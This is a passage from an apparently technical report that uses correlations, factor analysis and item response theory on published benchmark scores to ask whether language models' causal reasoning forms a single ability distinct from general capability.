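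The intervention level offers better evidence. Scores on its tasks correlate less with one another than scores at any other level, but some of its scenarios correlate almost perfectly. Scores on average treatment effects and controlled direct effects (the effect of a treatment when an intermediate variable is held fixed) correlate above 0.93. Correlations are also above 0.93 among three scenarios about choosing the right variables: backdoor adjustment, frontdoor adjustment and instrumental variables. Most tasks in the first two scenarios are calculations, while nearly all tasks in the other three show a graph of letters and offer three answers. Models that do well on one format do so whichever intervention concept it involves.

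Scores on tasks at different causal levels also correlate when the tasks share a format. Scores for controlled direct effects, an intervention scenario, correlate strongly with scores for natural indirect effects, a counterfactual scenario with the same mixture of yes/no questions and calculations. But format doesn't explain every correlation, because scores for average treatment effects also correlate with scores for spotting causal relations between events in a sentence, which involves no calculation.

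Whether arithmetic counts as method is also debatable. Campbell and Fiske wrote that the line between trait and method depends on what the tester wants to know. A slip in multiplication is an irrelevant error to someone testing whether a model understands interventions, but a hospital that wants a model to estimate treatment effects from its records needs the multiplication to be correct.

### Nineteen scenarios out of twenty-one

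Scores on 19 of CaLM's 21 scenarios correlate positively with one another, and the paper concludes that a model's causal reasoning ability is "cohesive, not limited to specific scenarios". The exceptions are collider bias and causal effect identification, in which the solver must judge whether an effect can be estimated when some common causes are unobserved.

These exceptions are weak evidence of separate skills, because most models were guessing. Half of the right answers in causal effect identification are "yes", so guessing would score about 50%, and the best model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, averaged 49.9%. Scores that differ only by luck can't be expected to correlate with scores on other tests. Collider bias has just 163 questions in each language, and every model except GPT-4 averaged about 53% or less. GPT-4 reached 97.8% when the prompt included worked examples of step-by-step reasoning, so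 the questions can be answered.

The 19 positive results are not strong evidence of a single ability either. The models range from OpenAI's ada, with 0.35 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to GPT-4, and 12 of the 28 come from OpenAI. In a group this varied, almost any two tests that the better models can do would correlate positively. Many of the weaker models also had trouble following instructions, and CaLM found that 26 of the 28 tended to give the same answer to different questions. A model that always answers "yes" gets a score equal to the share of questions whose correct answer is "yes". If it does this on several tests, its scores on them will be related without any reasoning about causes. Psychologists had noticed such habits in people by the 1940s and called them response sets.

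### Fifteen models on five tests

CaLM reports most results as averages over several data sets, which makes it hard to see how the best-known tests relate to one another. *CausalEval* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives separate scores for nine causal tests, including the five described at the start of this report. A later version added models from early 2025. The scores below come from direct questions, with no worked examples and no request to reason step by step. The last three models are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

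| Model | COPA | e-CARE | CRASS | CLadder | Corr2Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 86.2 | 63.4 | 56.7 | 55.0 | 24.2 |
| Mistral-8×7B | 75.2 | 58.6 | 58.3 | 57.8 | 40.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 91.2 | 69.4 | 76.7 | 56.8 | 31.0 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 94.0 | 70.0 | 86.7 | 57.6 | 23.8 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 81.4 | 62.8 | 61.7 | 53.0 | 36.0 |
| LLaMA3-70B | 98.0 | 76.6 | 88.3 | 59.2 | 27.2 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 82.4 | 61.2 | 66.7 | 53.6 | 37.2 |
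| LLaMA3.1-70B | 98.2 | 78.2 | 88.3 | 59.2 | 23.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.0 | 83.0 | 95.0 | 62.0 | 35.0 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 89.8 | 72.0 | 75.0 | 52.4 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4o | 100.0 | 85.0 | 95.0 | 61.0 | 47.0 |
| Claude 3.5 | 98.0 | 72.0 | 95.0 | 70.0 | 45.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100.0 | 84.0 | 95.0 | 92.0 | 38.0 |
| o1 | 100.0 | 80.0 | 96.7 | 89.0 | 59.0 |
| o3-mini | 99.8 | 79.6 | 93.3 | 92.2 | 60.6 |

To find the correlation between CLadder and Corr2Cause, start with the averages, which are 64.7 and 37.9. OpenAI's o3-mini is 27.5 points above average on CLadder and 22.7 above on Corr2Cause, and the product of these distances is 623. GPT-3.5-turbo is 12.3 below average on CLadder and 3.9 above on Corr2Cause, which gives −48. The products for all 15 models add up to 1,546. The squared distances add up to 2,868 for CLadder and 1,891 for Corr2Cause, so

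r = 1,546 / √(2,868 × 1,891) = 0.66.

The same calculation for every pair of tests, with and without the three reasoning models, gives:

| Pair of tests | All 15 models | Without reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| COPA and CRASS | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| COPA and e-CARE | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| e-CARE and CRASS | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| CLadder and Corr2Cause | 0.66 | 0.27 |
| CLadder and CRASS | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| CLadder and COPA | 0.60 | 0.61 |
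| CLadder and e-CARE | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Corr2Cause and CRASS | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| Corr2Cause and e-CARE | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Corr2Cause and COPA | 0.25 | −0.08 |

COPA, e-CARE and CRASS agree very closely. All three depend on everyday knowledge and have short multiple-choice answers, so a realistic version of Thomson's sampling theory would predict this agreement. Only CRASS is about counterfactuals, but this makes no visible difference. Similarly, CaLM's scenario based on COPA and e-CARE correlates above 0.93 with its counterfactual scenario, which includes CRASS. If everyday tests fail to separate causal knowledge from causal reasoning, as Clarke and colleagues object, the three may agree so well because they all measure causal knowledge.

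Researchers' categories are a poor guide to which tests agree. Yu and colleagues class both COPA and Corr2Cause as causal discovery, but the two correlate at only 0.25. A third test in that category, NPDS, covers the diagnosis of nerve pain and correlates at −0.45 with Corr2Cause. The "causal inference" category consists of CLadder and CRAB, which tests how well models judge the strength of causes in long texts. These two correlate at 0.28.

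### The two formal tests

CLadder and Corr2Cause are the most interesting pair because both state the facts in the question and require formal rules. Their correlation of 0.66 is not good evidence for a shared ability, because it comes mostly from o1 and o3-mini, which contribute 1,134 of the 1,546 in the numerator. The correlation falls to 0.27 without the three reasoning models, and to −0.07 without Claude 3.5 as well. Even with all 15 models, the rank correlation is only 0.44.

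Leaving out the highest scorers narrows the range of scores, which usually lowers a correlation, so 0.27 is not necessarily more accurate than 0.66. The difference between the two figures suggests that whatever makes o1 and o3-mini better at CLadder also makes them better at Corr2Cause, while the smaller differences among ordinary models are mostly specific to one test.

DeepSeek-R1 complicates this account. Its developers trained it from the same base model as DeepSeek-V3, so the two differ mainly in later training. R1 scores 30 points higher on CLadder but only three points higher on Corr2Cause. The CLadder gain may come more from better arithmetic than from better causal reasoning. When Yu and colleagues let GPT-4o use Python scripts for its calculations, its CLadder score rose from 61% to 76%, but its Corr2Cause score rose only from 47% to 49%. With the scripts, its score on e-CARE, which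 requires no calculation, fell from 85% to 73%.

### What the scores can't tell apart

Some of these correlations are lower than they should be because a test was too easy. Eight of the 15 models score at least 98% on COPA, so their COPA scores barely differ, even though their CLadder scores range from 59% to 92%. Among those eight, even COPA and e-CARE correlate at only about 0.6, so the two tests' overall correlation of 0.93 depends heavily on the weaker models.

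Small samples of questions also lower correlations. To save money, Yu and colleagues tested five of the models, including DeepSeek-R1 and o1, on 100 random questions per test. CRASS seems to have used only 60 questions, since every score on it is a multiple of one-sixtieth. If a model would get 60% of all CLadder questions right, its score on a random 100 has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or 4.9 percentage points. That is about as large as the standard deviation of CLadder scores among the 12 ordinary models, which is 4.8 points. In that group, the correlation between CLadder and Corr2Cause would not be positive without Claude 3.5, which was one of the models tested on only 100 questions.

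Corr2Cause has two possible answers, so random guessing would score about 50%, but 13 of the 15 models score lower. If the figures are accuracies, as the table's caption says, the models must be giving unusable answers or, more likely, calling far too many hypotheses valid when most are not. The scores may therefore rank models partly by how rarely they answer "valid", which would be another response set.

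The ranking on Corr2Cause is also unstable. Yu and colleagues tested the 12 ordinary models again, this time asking them to reason step by step. Across those models, scores from the two runs correlate at 0.97 on COPA and 0.78 on CLadder, but only 0.28 on Corr2Cause, where Gemma-2-27B rose from 23.8% to 42.4% and Claude 3.5 fell from 45% to 35%.

A test that barely agrees with itself can't agree closely with anything else. In classical test theory, the correlation that we observe between two tests is

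r(observed) = r(true) × √(reliability of test a × reliability of test b).

If we treat each test's agreement between the two runs as a rough measure of its reliability, even a perfect correlation between CLadder and Corr2Cause would appear as only about 0.47 among these 12 models (√(0.78 × 0.28)). The observed 0.27 would then correspond to a true correlation of nearly 0.6. This correction is crude, since reasoning step by step may change which skills a model uses, but it suggests the low observed correlation is compatible with a good deal of shared ability. The same correction cannot make the −0.08 correlation between COPA and Corr2Cause positive.

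All the correlations are less certain than they look because some of the models are related. LLaMA3-70B and LLaMA3.1-70B have identical scores on CLadder and CRASS and differ by 0.2 points on COPA, so they are closer to one observation than two. The 15 models come from only six developers. Even if all 15 were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be 0.23 to 0.88 for the correlation of 0.66, and −0.36 to 0.73 for the correlation of 0.27 among the 12 models left after removing the reasoning models. These intervals overlap so much that the effect of removing the reasoning models could be partly chance. The contrast between everyday and formal tests is more secure because the intervals don't overlap. The interval is 0.84 to 0.98 for COPA and CRASS, and −0.30 to 0.68 for COPA and Corr2Cause.

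### Newer models

CaLM and *CausalEval* are out of date, because the best models of late 2026 are far ahead of any they cover. CLadder may no longer separate strong models, since two reasoning models had already reached 92% by early 2025, close to the 94.8% Yu and colleagues report for humans.

*METER* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a new test, provides the best 2026 data on the levels of the ladder. It has 4,145 short passages, each with a discovery question, an intervention question and a counterfactual question, all with five options. It includes only cause-effect pairs that three advanced models could not recognise as causal without the passage, so knowledge of the world should help less than it does on COPA. In one passage a patient has a blocked artery, and the questions are about what caused the lack of blood to the heart, what a procedure to open the artery would do, and whether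 earlier detection would have reduced the damage.

Across the 12 models tested, which include GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, intervention and counterfactual scores correlate at 0.98. Discovery scores correlate at 0.91 with intervention and 0.87 with counterfactuals. Qwen3-0.6B, a tiny model that scores far below the others, inflates all three correlations. Without it, they fall to 0.96, 0.69 and 0.78 respectively. Discovery may correlate somewhat less with the other two because it is too easy, as the other 11 models all score between 86% and 94% on it.

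Models may also fail in different ways on different types of causal question. When Gemini 3 Flash got a discovery question wrong, it chose a true but irrelevant fact from the passage 46% of the time. On intervention and counterfactual questions, its most common mistake was to choose an answer that the passage didn't support.

The 0.96 may overstate how closely METER's three traits are related, because METER measures them all with one method, a problem Campbell and Fiske warned about. The questions for all three traits use the same passages and five-option format, and Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted them all, so a skill such as careful reading would raise all three scores together.

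Yu and Zhou come closer to comparing separate tests, with results for up to 14 models on CLadder, CRASS and e-CARE. But on CLadder's association questions, five of their smaller models score between 48.8% and 55.0%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, so we can learn little from those scores about agreement between levels. A proper matrix would need the same causal problem in several formats. The hospital example could be one item, with versions that use plain words, use letters for variables, or require the exact recovery rate. Models that handle confounding well in one version should then handle it well in the others, and better than they handle a different causal problem in the same format.

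## Factor analysis: how many dimensions the scores need

Five tests form only ten pairs, so their correlations can be read one at a time, but the 46 tasks in CaLM form 1,035 pairs. Factor analysis estimates how few unobserved variables could produce all the correlations together. If one variable were enough for a varied set of causal tests, that would support a single capability, although many small skills of the kind Thomson described could give the same result. If the tests required several variables, the analysis would show which tests belong together.

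No one appears to have published a factor analysis of causal tests across language models. This section's calculations on causal tests address the question directly, but they cover only 15 models. The published studies cover general benchmarks, so they can only suggest what a causal study would find.

### The common factor model

Spearman explained scores with one factor, g. The common factor model extends this to any number of factors. With two, a language model's standardised score on test i is

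zᵢ = λᵢ₁f₁ + λᵢ₂f₂ + uᵢ,

where f₁ and f₂ are the model's levels on the two factors, λᵢ₁ and λᵢ₂ are the test's loadings on them, and uᵢ is the unique part: luck, plus any skill that no other test in the set requires. The unique parts don't correlate with the factors or with one another, so the tests correlate only because of the factors. If the factors are also uncorrelated, the correlation between tests i and j is

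rᵢⱼ = λᵢ₁λⱼ₁ + λᵢ₂λⱼ₂.

Suppose one factor is everyday knowledge and the other is skill with formal rules. If CLadder has loadings of 0.4 and 0.7 on them and Corr2Cause has loadings of 0.1 and 0.8, the two tests correlate at 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.60. The factors account for 0.4² + 0.7² = 65% of the variance in CLadder scores (the test's "communality"), and the other 35% is unique. A researcher starts with only the correlations and estimates the loadings that best reproduce them.

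Principal component analysis produces similar-looking output, but its percentages of variance aren't comparable with those from factor analysis because it doesn't separate the variance that tests share from the variance unique to each test. If four tests were completely unrelated, a factor analysis would find no common factor, while the first principal component would still account for 25% of the variance. If every pair of p tests correlates at r, a single factor accounts for a share r of the variance and the first component for (1 + (p − 1)r)/p. For four tests that correlate at 0.5, these shares are 50% and 62.5%.

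In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) applied both methods to the same table of scores. For 13 models, they compared the results with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers. The average of a model's factor scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with its Arena rating, compared with 0.28 for the average of its component scores. That favours factor analysis, but a plain average of the benchmark scores had a higher correlation than either, at about 0.86.

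### How many factors to keep

Most rules for choosing the number of factors use eigenvalues, which are the variances of the principal components when the squared weights in each component add up to 1. Each component captures as much variance as possible while being uncorrelated with the earlier ones. There are as many eigenvalues as tests, and they add up to the number of tests.

Yu and colleagues published scores for 15 models on two everyday tests of causal reasoning, COPA and e-CARE, and two formal ones, CLadder and Corr2Cause. Across these models, the everyday tests correlate at 0.93 and the formal tests at 0.66, while the four correlations between an everyday test and a formal one average 0.44. The eigenvalues of the correlation matrix are 2.71, 0.97, 0.26 and 0.07, so the first component accounts for 68% of the variance and the second for 24%.

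Kaiser's rule keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, because a component with less variance than a single test summarizes the scores poorly. Here it keeps one factor. But the scores fail Spearman's check for a single factor, which requires three products of correlations to be equal. The product of the two correlations within pairs is 0.93 × 0.66 = 0.61, while the products of the correlations between pairs are 0.60 × 0.32 = 0.19 and 0.59 × 0.25 = 0.15.

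Algebra shows why Kaiser's rule misses the two pairs. Suppose a set has two groups of m tests, and tests correlate at w within a group and at b between groups. The second eigenvalue is 1 + (m − 1)w − mb. If all the tests have equal loadings, the correlation between the two factors is b/w. With two tests per group, the second eigenvalue is above 1 only if w is more than twice b, so the rule misses the second factor whenever the factors correlate at more than 0.5. With ten tests per group, it misses the second factor only when they correlate at more than 0.9.

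The rule's result is also fragile. Adding CRASS, a third everyday test, raises the second eigenvalue to 1.04. Keeping the original four tests but leaving out the three reasoning models raises it to 1.09. With either change, the rule keeps two factors.

Some researchers instead use a scree plot, which shows the eigenvalues in descending order, and keep the factors before the line levels off. Here the line drops steeply to 0.97 and then again to 0.26, so keeping either one factor or two is defensible.

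In parallel analysis, which John Horn proposed in 1965, the researcher shuffles each test's scores among the models thousands of times and keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than 95% of the corresponding eigenvalues from the shuffled scores. This guards against mistaking chance correlations, which can be sizeable in small samples, for real factors. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applied the method to four general benchmarks. The threshold for the second eigenvalue was 1.30 with 22 models and 1.48 with eight, so the threshold for 15 models is probably in between. The second eigenvalue from the causal tests, 0.97, is far below that.

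But the comparison with shuffled scores, though fair for the first eigenvalue, is much too strict for the second. The four eigenvalues add up to four, so a first eigenvalue of 2.71 leaves only 1.29 for the other three together. Shuffled scores have no dominant factor, so their second eigenvalue isn't reduced in this way. Even in general use, the method gives the wrong number of factors in about a quarter of cases, according to a finding cited in Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*.

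It is fairer to compare the scores with what a single factor would produce. A one-factor model that roughly fits the other five correlations predicts a correlation of 0.18 between CLadder and Corr2Cause, but the actual correlation is 0.66. The prediction is just below the 95% confidence interval, which starts at 0.23. This is some evidence for a second dimension, but without the reasoning models the correlation is 0.27, which is compatible with a single factor.

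### Rotation

Even when researchers agree on the number of factors, the loadings are not settled. They can rotate a two-factor solution, which means replacing the two factors with new mixtures of them, without changing how well it reproduces the correlations. A method called varimax keeps the factors uncorrelated and favours loadings that are either large or close to zero. Another, oblimin, allows the factors to correlate. These are the loadings of the four causal tests on the first two principal components, before and after a varimax rotation:

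| Test | First, unrotated | Second, unrotated | First, rotated | Second, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 0.88 | −0.44 | 0.97 | 0.16 |
| e-CARE | 0.89 | −0.39 | 0.95 | 0.21 |
| CLadder | 0.86 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Corr2Cause | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.09 | 0.96 |

Before rotation, all four tests load heavily on the first component, which looks like a general causal ability. After rotation, the two components instead seem to be an everyday ability and a formal one, with CLadder loading on both. Their shares of variance change from 68% and 24% to 53% and 39%. Both versions describe the same correlations equally well, so neither a large first component nor separate factors after a varimax rotation is evidence about whether a general ability exists.

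### Rival models for a set of causal tests

Confirmatory factor analysis avoids this ambiguity. The researcher decides in advance which tests load on which factors, and then checks how closely the correlations implied by the model match the real ones. For causal tests, at least four models are worth comparing:

- One factor: every test loads on a single causal ability.
- Correlated factors: each test loads on one of several factors, such as one for each level of the causal ladder. The closer the correlations between the factors are to 1, the less reason there is to separate them.
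- General plus specific factors, or a bifactor model: every test loads on a general factor, and tests of the same kind also share a narrower one. Tests of different kinds then correlate at gᵢgⱼ and tests of the same kind at gᵢgⱼ + sᵢsⱼ, where g and s are the general and specific loadings.
- Format factors: each test loads on one factor for its content and another for its format, such as multiple choice or calculation. This is Campbell and Fiske's matrix in the form of a statistical model.

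The bifactor model helps determine whether an average of causal scores measures mostly one thing. Suppose the four causal tests, two everyday and two formal, have equal loadings on a general factor. The correlations between everyday and formal tests average 0.44, so the general factor accounts for 44% of the variance in each test. The sum of the four standardised scores has a variance of 10.7, and the general factor contributes 16 × 0.44 = 7.04 of this, or 66%. Statisticians call this share omega hierarchical. By this rough estimate, about a third of the variation in the total comes from other sources, mainly what the two everyday tests share with each other and what the two formal tests share with each other.

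Four tests are too few to choose between these factor models, because they give only six correlations. A one-factor model has four unknowns and a model with two correlated factors has five, but a bifactor model with two specific factors has eight. A model with format factors needs even more tests. Three kinds of causal problem in three formats would make nine tests, with 36 correlations to estimate 24 unknowns. CaLM has too many gaps to fill this three-by-three table.

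Even the model with two correlated factors gives an impossible result for the four tests. If CLadder and Corr2Cause depend on a formal factor and COPA on an everyday one, we can calculate CLadder's squared loading from the correlations among the three: 0.66 × 0.60 / 0.25 = 1.58. A squared loading is a share of a test's variance, so it can't be more than 1. Small samples often produce such results, known as Heywood cases. This one could also arise because CLadder depends on both factors, as its rotated loadings suggest.

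### One factor, three or eight

Studies of general benchmarks have found between one and eight factors. Burnell, Hao and colleagues believed their 2023 paper, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, was the first such study. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analysed scores from the website Artificial Analysis as background to their own new benchmark.

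| Study | Models | Tests | How the number was chosen | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Hull method, which balances fit against simplicity | Three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Parallel analysis, then model fit | A general factor and one narrower factor |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Kaiser's rule and a target of 85% of the variance | Eight factors |
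| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Parallel analysis | One factor |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | Kaiser's rule and parallel analysis | One component |

These results conflict less than they seem to. A kind of test can form its own factor only if the set contains several tests of that kind. The study with eight factors used 44 benchmarks, which range from summarising news to judging legal contracts. Its rule for keeping factors was also lenient. With 60 models and 44 tests, random scores would produce a largest eigenvalue above 3 and more than a dozen above 1. One of the eight factors, social and ethical judgment, has no loading above 0.38. But the solution isn't just noise, because all eight factors reappeared, rotated by less than 14 degrees, when Maimon and colleagues left out 30% of the models at random.

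At the other extreme, Haznitrama and colleagues found a single factor that accounts for 75% of the variance, and all ten of their benchmarks load above 0.76 on it. But parallel analysis tends to miss factors that come after a dominant one, so their result is good evidence of a strong general factor and weak evidence that it is the only factor.

Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests had an average correlation of 0.73, and parallel analysis suggested one factor, but a one-factor model fitted badly. A two-factor model did little better, and its solution was unstable, with one loading of 1.07. The model they had planned, with four abilities under a general one, produced impossible negative variances. They settled on a bifactor model with a general factor and a narrower factor for knowledge and reading. The general factor accounts for 65.6% of the variance, compared with 40% to 50% in studies of people.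 Omega hierarchical was 0.94, so a total score on these tests almost entirely reflects the general factor.

That figure probably exaggerates how general the factor is. Nine of the 12 tests come from a single benchmark, MMLU, which has four-option questions on school and professional subjects, so these nine share a format and a source. Ilić and Gignac also chose the bifactor model after other models had failed, and let three pairs of tests correlate beyond what the factors predicted, one of them based on fit statistics. A model adjusted this way needs testing on new data.

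Burnell and colleagues' three factors are comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word of a text). Together they account for 82% of the variance. Comprehension and reasoning correlate at 0.51, so the factors are related but far from identical. The fit was poor, which Burnell and colleagues attribute to their small sample. The comparative fit index was 0.70, whereas Ilić and Gignac wanted at least 0.95. A Bayesian analysis, which works better with small samples, gave nearly the same three groups of tasks.

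However, a second method can't correct for an unusual set of models. On the reasoning factor, two closely related OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, scored 3.1 and 3.6 standard deviations above average, while the next best model scored 1.0. Those two models account for 78% of the sum of squared scores across all 29 models. The "reasoning" factor therefore largely reflects whatever set these two models apart from the rest, just as o1 and o3-mini produce most of the agreement between CLadder and Corr2Cause.

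In these studies, HellaSwag, in which the solver chooses the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, has a loading of 0.88 on comprehension and −0.04 on reasoning. GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, has loadings of 0.04 and 0.96. These are the most informative results for causal tests because COPA closely resembles HellaSwag and CLadder has much in common with GSM8K. If causal tests follow the same pattern, a factor analysis will separate everyday tests from formal ones. It would do the same with tests unrelated to causation, so finding those two factors would not show that there are two kinds of causal reasoning.

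### Has the general factor become weaker?

The number of factors may also depend on when the models came out. Krakauer collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, grouped them by release period, and ran a principal component analysis on each group's scores on four benchmarks (MMLU, GSM8K, a set of competition mathematics problems and a programming test). The first component accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models released from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven released from April to September 2024, and 64% among four released after that.

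Krakauer explains the decline by a change in how companies build models. In the first of these periods, they all trained larger models on more data, so all abilities improved together. Later they began to specialise in reasoning, programming or the use of tools. If that is right, a factor analysis based on older models could overstate how closely abilities correlate in today's models.

The 64% figure is too uncertain to support this. Scores from four models give at most three eigenvalues above zero. With four tests, the eigenvalues sum to four, so those three average 1.33, and a second eigenvalue above 1 is unremarkable even in random scores. The second eigenvalue given for this period, 1.88, also can't be right, because a first component that accounts for 64% of the total leaves only 1.44. The reported value seems to be inflated by a factor of 4/3 (the number of models divided by one less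 than that number), so the correct value would be about 1.41. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few for a statistical test.

The drop from 92% to 80% is more interesting, but higher scores may explain it. Scores near the maximum tend to lower correlations, as with COPA, and the average score on a version of the test set with a fifth benchmark rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods. The samples are also tiny. The average correlation in the second period was 0.73, and the 95% confidence interval for a single correlation of that size among seven models runs from about −0.05 to 0.96. Ilić and Gignac found the same average correlation among 591 models, so even the drop to 80% leaves a strong general factor.

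The article's method can explain its evidence of trade-offs between abilities. Krakauer subtracted the first component from the scores on five benchmarks, found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, and concluded that models gain one ability partly at the expense of another. With five tests, the subtraction alone produces an average correlation of about −1/4. The tests have nearly equal weights in the component, so what is left of each model's scores adds up to almost zero, and a surplus on one test requires a deficit on the others. Despite this effect, competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions still correlated at 0.59, and school mathematics and programming at 0.53, which suggests two narrower groups underneath the general factor.

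### From test scores to single questions

All of these studies analysed total scores. Researchers can learn more from the answers to individual questions, but they need a different statistical model because each answer is either right or wrong. Answers to an easy question and a hard one can't correlate perfectly even if both questions measure the same ability, so an ordinary factor analysis may produce factors that only separate easy questions from hard ones.

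Item response theory solves this by modelling the probability of a correct answer. In its two-parameter version,

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the ability of the language model, b is the difficulty of the question and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model whose ability is one unit above a question's difficulty has a 73% chance of answering correctly if a = 1 and an 88% chance if a = 2. Since a(θ − b) equals aθ − ab, this is the one-factor model again, with a as the loading, inside a curve that keeps the probability between 0 and 1. It can include more factors in the same way. Huang and Gu (2026), in *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference*, extend the statistical theory to tables with many missing answers, which are common because testing every model on every question is expensive.

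Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, applied the method to 1,000 language models' answers to all 14,042 MMLU questions. They compared a statistical model with one ability to a statistical model with two, one for science and mathematics questions and one for all the others. The estimated correlation between the two abilities was 0.965, with practically no chance that it was above 0.99. The two-ability model also predicted held-out answers better.

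The two abilities are therefore statistically distinct, but the practical difference is slight. Across the 703,696 held-back answers, adding the second ability raised the predicted probability of the actual result by an average of about 0.03%. For most models, one ability predicts the answers nearly as well as two. The exceptions include some models trained for reasoning, such as Qwen2-72B, whose ability was 0.88 standard deviations higher in science and mathematics than in other subjects.

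If questions on physics and law measure abilities that correlate at 0.965, a similar correlation between interventional and counterfactual questions would not be evidence of a specifically causal ability. In a large enough sample, almost any two sets of questions will be statistically distinct, so the size of the correlation matters more than whether it differs from 1.

### How many models a causal study would need

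Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions in eight subject areas. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (Sharma, Nadela and Matteson, 2026) examines whether the subjects measure separate abilities. The usable data were answers from 29 models to 428 questions, which were too few models for a confirmatory factor analysis. The usual fit statistics require inverting the table of correlations between all 428 questions, which is impossible with answers from only 29 models.

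Sharma and colleagues instead used four simpler statistics, and compared each with its values in thousands of simulated exams that assumed a single ability. The most sensitive statistic measured how much a question's subject explained which models got it right. Subject accounted for 3.5% of the variation in the main components of the answers, close to the simulated average of 3.1%, so this statistic showed no sign of separate abilities. Only one of the four statistics didn't match the simulations. Models' accuracies in different subjects had a median rank correlation of 0.43, while the simulations averaged 0.68 and only 0.6% of them produced a value as low. They conclude that one factor dominates, though models' rankings vary between subjects somewhat more than a single factor predicts.

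Existing causal data have the same limitation, since even CaLM covers only 28 models. Adding models helps only if they differ enough from each other. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and kept 591 after removing near-duplicates. The 1,000 models in the MMLU study cover 50 combinations of model family and size.

Researchers could use simulations like these to estimate what a causal study could detect before running it. With 29 models and 428 questions, the most sensitive statistic detected separate abilities in 79% of simulated exams when the abilities correlated at 0.8, but in about a third when they correlated at 0.9. A causal study of that size could probably distinguish everyday from formal causal tests if the underlying abilities correlate at around 0.5. It would have little chance of separating interventional from counterfactual reasoning if the two are as closely related as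 they appear to be from METER's scores.

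## Is a causal score different from a general ability score?

Scores on different causal tests may correlate simply because better language models are better at nearly everything. If models that do well on CLadder also do well on Corr2Cause, this is evidence of a separate causal ability only if CLadder scores correlate less strongly with scores on tests of arithmetic, reading or general knowledge. Psychologists say a test has discriminant validity if its correlations with tests of other traits or abilities are low enough to show that it measures something different.

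Bean and colleagues say a test should ideally correlate with tests of similar things and no others. Tests of language models can't meet that standard, because almost all benchmarks correlate, as they did in Ilić and Gignac's study. More realistically, causal tests should correlate more strongly with one another than with other tests. CaLM, *CausalEval* and METER can't show whether they do, because they contain only causal questions. The evidence has to come from studies of other abilities and from one causal task in a general benchmark.

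### Reasoning tests and knowledge tests

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They sorted the benchmarks into 11 categories, which included reasoning, knowledge and bias but not causal reasoning. Reasoning benchmarks often correlated as strongly with knowledge benchmarks as with each other.

Answers to individual questions showed the same thing. For each pair of benchmarks, Desai and colleagues fitted one statistical model with a single ability and another with a separate ability for each benchmark, then compared how well they predicted held-back answers. They measured this by AUC, the chance that a statistical model rates a randomly chosen right answer as more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. Using separate abilities raised AUC by an average of 0.016 for pairs of reasoning benchmarks and 0.011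 for pairs of one reasoning and one knowledge benchmark. By this measure, reasoning benchmarks differ from knowledge benchmarks no more than they differ from each other.

The method can detect some differences between abilities. Modeling the two abilities separately raised the AUC by 0.062 when one benchmark measured whether models refuse harmful requests and the other measured whether they avoid refusing harmless ones. But this difference is easy to detect, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do badly on the other.

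Sharing a scoring format predicted agreement between two benchmarks more strongly than sharing a category did. In Desai and colleagues' regression on pairs of benchmarks, the coefficient was 0.275 for a shared format and 0.138 for a shared category. When they classified formats only by whether a language model did the scoring, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and category no longer predicted agreement.

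They also check whether a test is mislabelled by comparing its average correlation with tests in its own category to its average correlation with tests in another. BBQ, a well-known bias benchmark, had an average correlation 0.15 higher with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym, and the model has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model may miss it because of prejudice or poor reasoning. The same check would show whether COPA belongs with Corr2Cause or with non-causal tests of everyday knowledge.

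### Subtracting general ability

Suppose that two causal tests correlate at 0.70, and that each correlates at 0.80 with a general index, such as a model's average score on many non-causal benchmarks. (All the figures in this example are invented.) To find out how much the causal tests agree beyond what the index explains, we can predict each causal score from the index, subtract the prediction, and correlate what is left. The result is the partial correlation:

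r(ab·g) = [r(ab) − r(ag) × r(bg)] / √[(1 − r(ag)²) × (1 − r(bg)²)],

where a and b are the causal tests and g is the index. The index alone would make the tests correlate at 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64, which leaves 0.06 in the numerator. Each test has 1 − 0.64 = 0.36 of its variance left, so the partial correlation is 0.06/0.36, or about 0.17.

Controlling for the index reduces the correlation between tests a and b from 0.70 to 0.17, so test b adds little to a prediction of test a. The index alone explains 64% of the variance in test a scores, and adding test b raises that to only 65%. A partial correlation this small is also hard to detect. With 15 models, the number in *CausalEval*, the 95% confidence interval would run from −0.40 to 0.64. We would need about 280 unrelated models to have an 80% chance of distinguishing 0.17 from zero.

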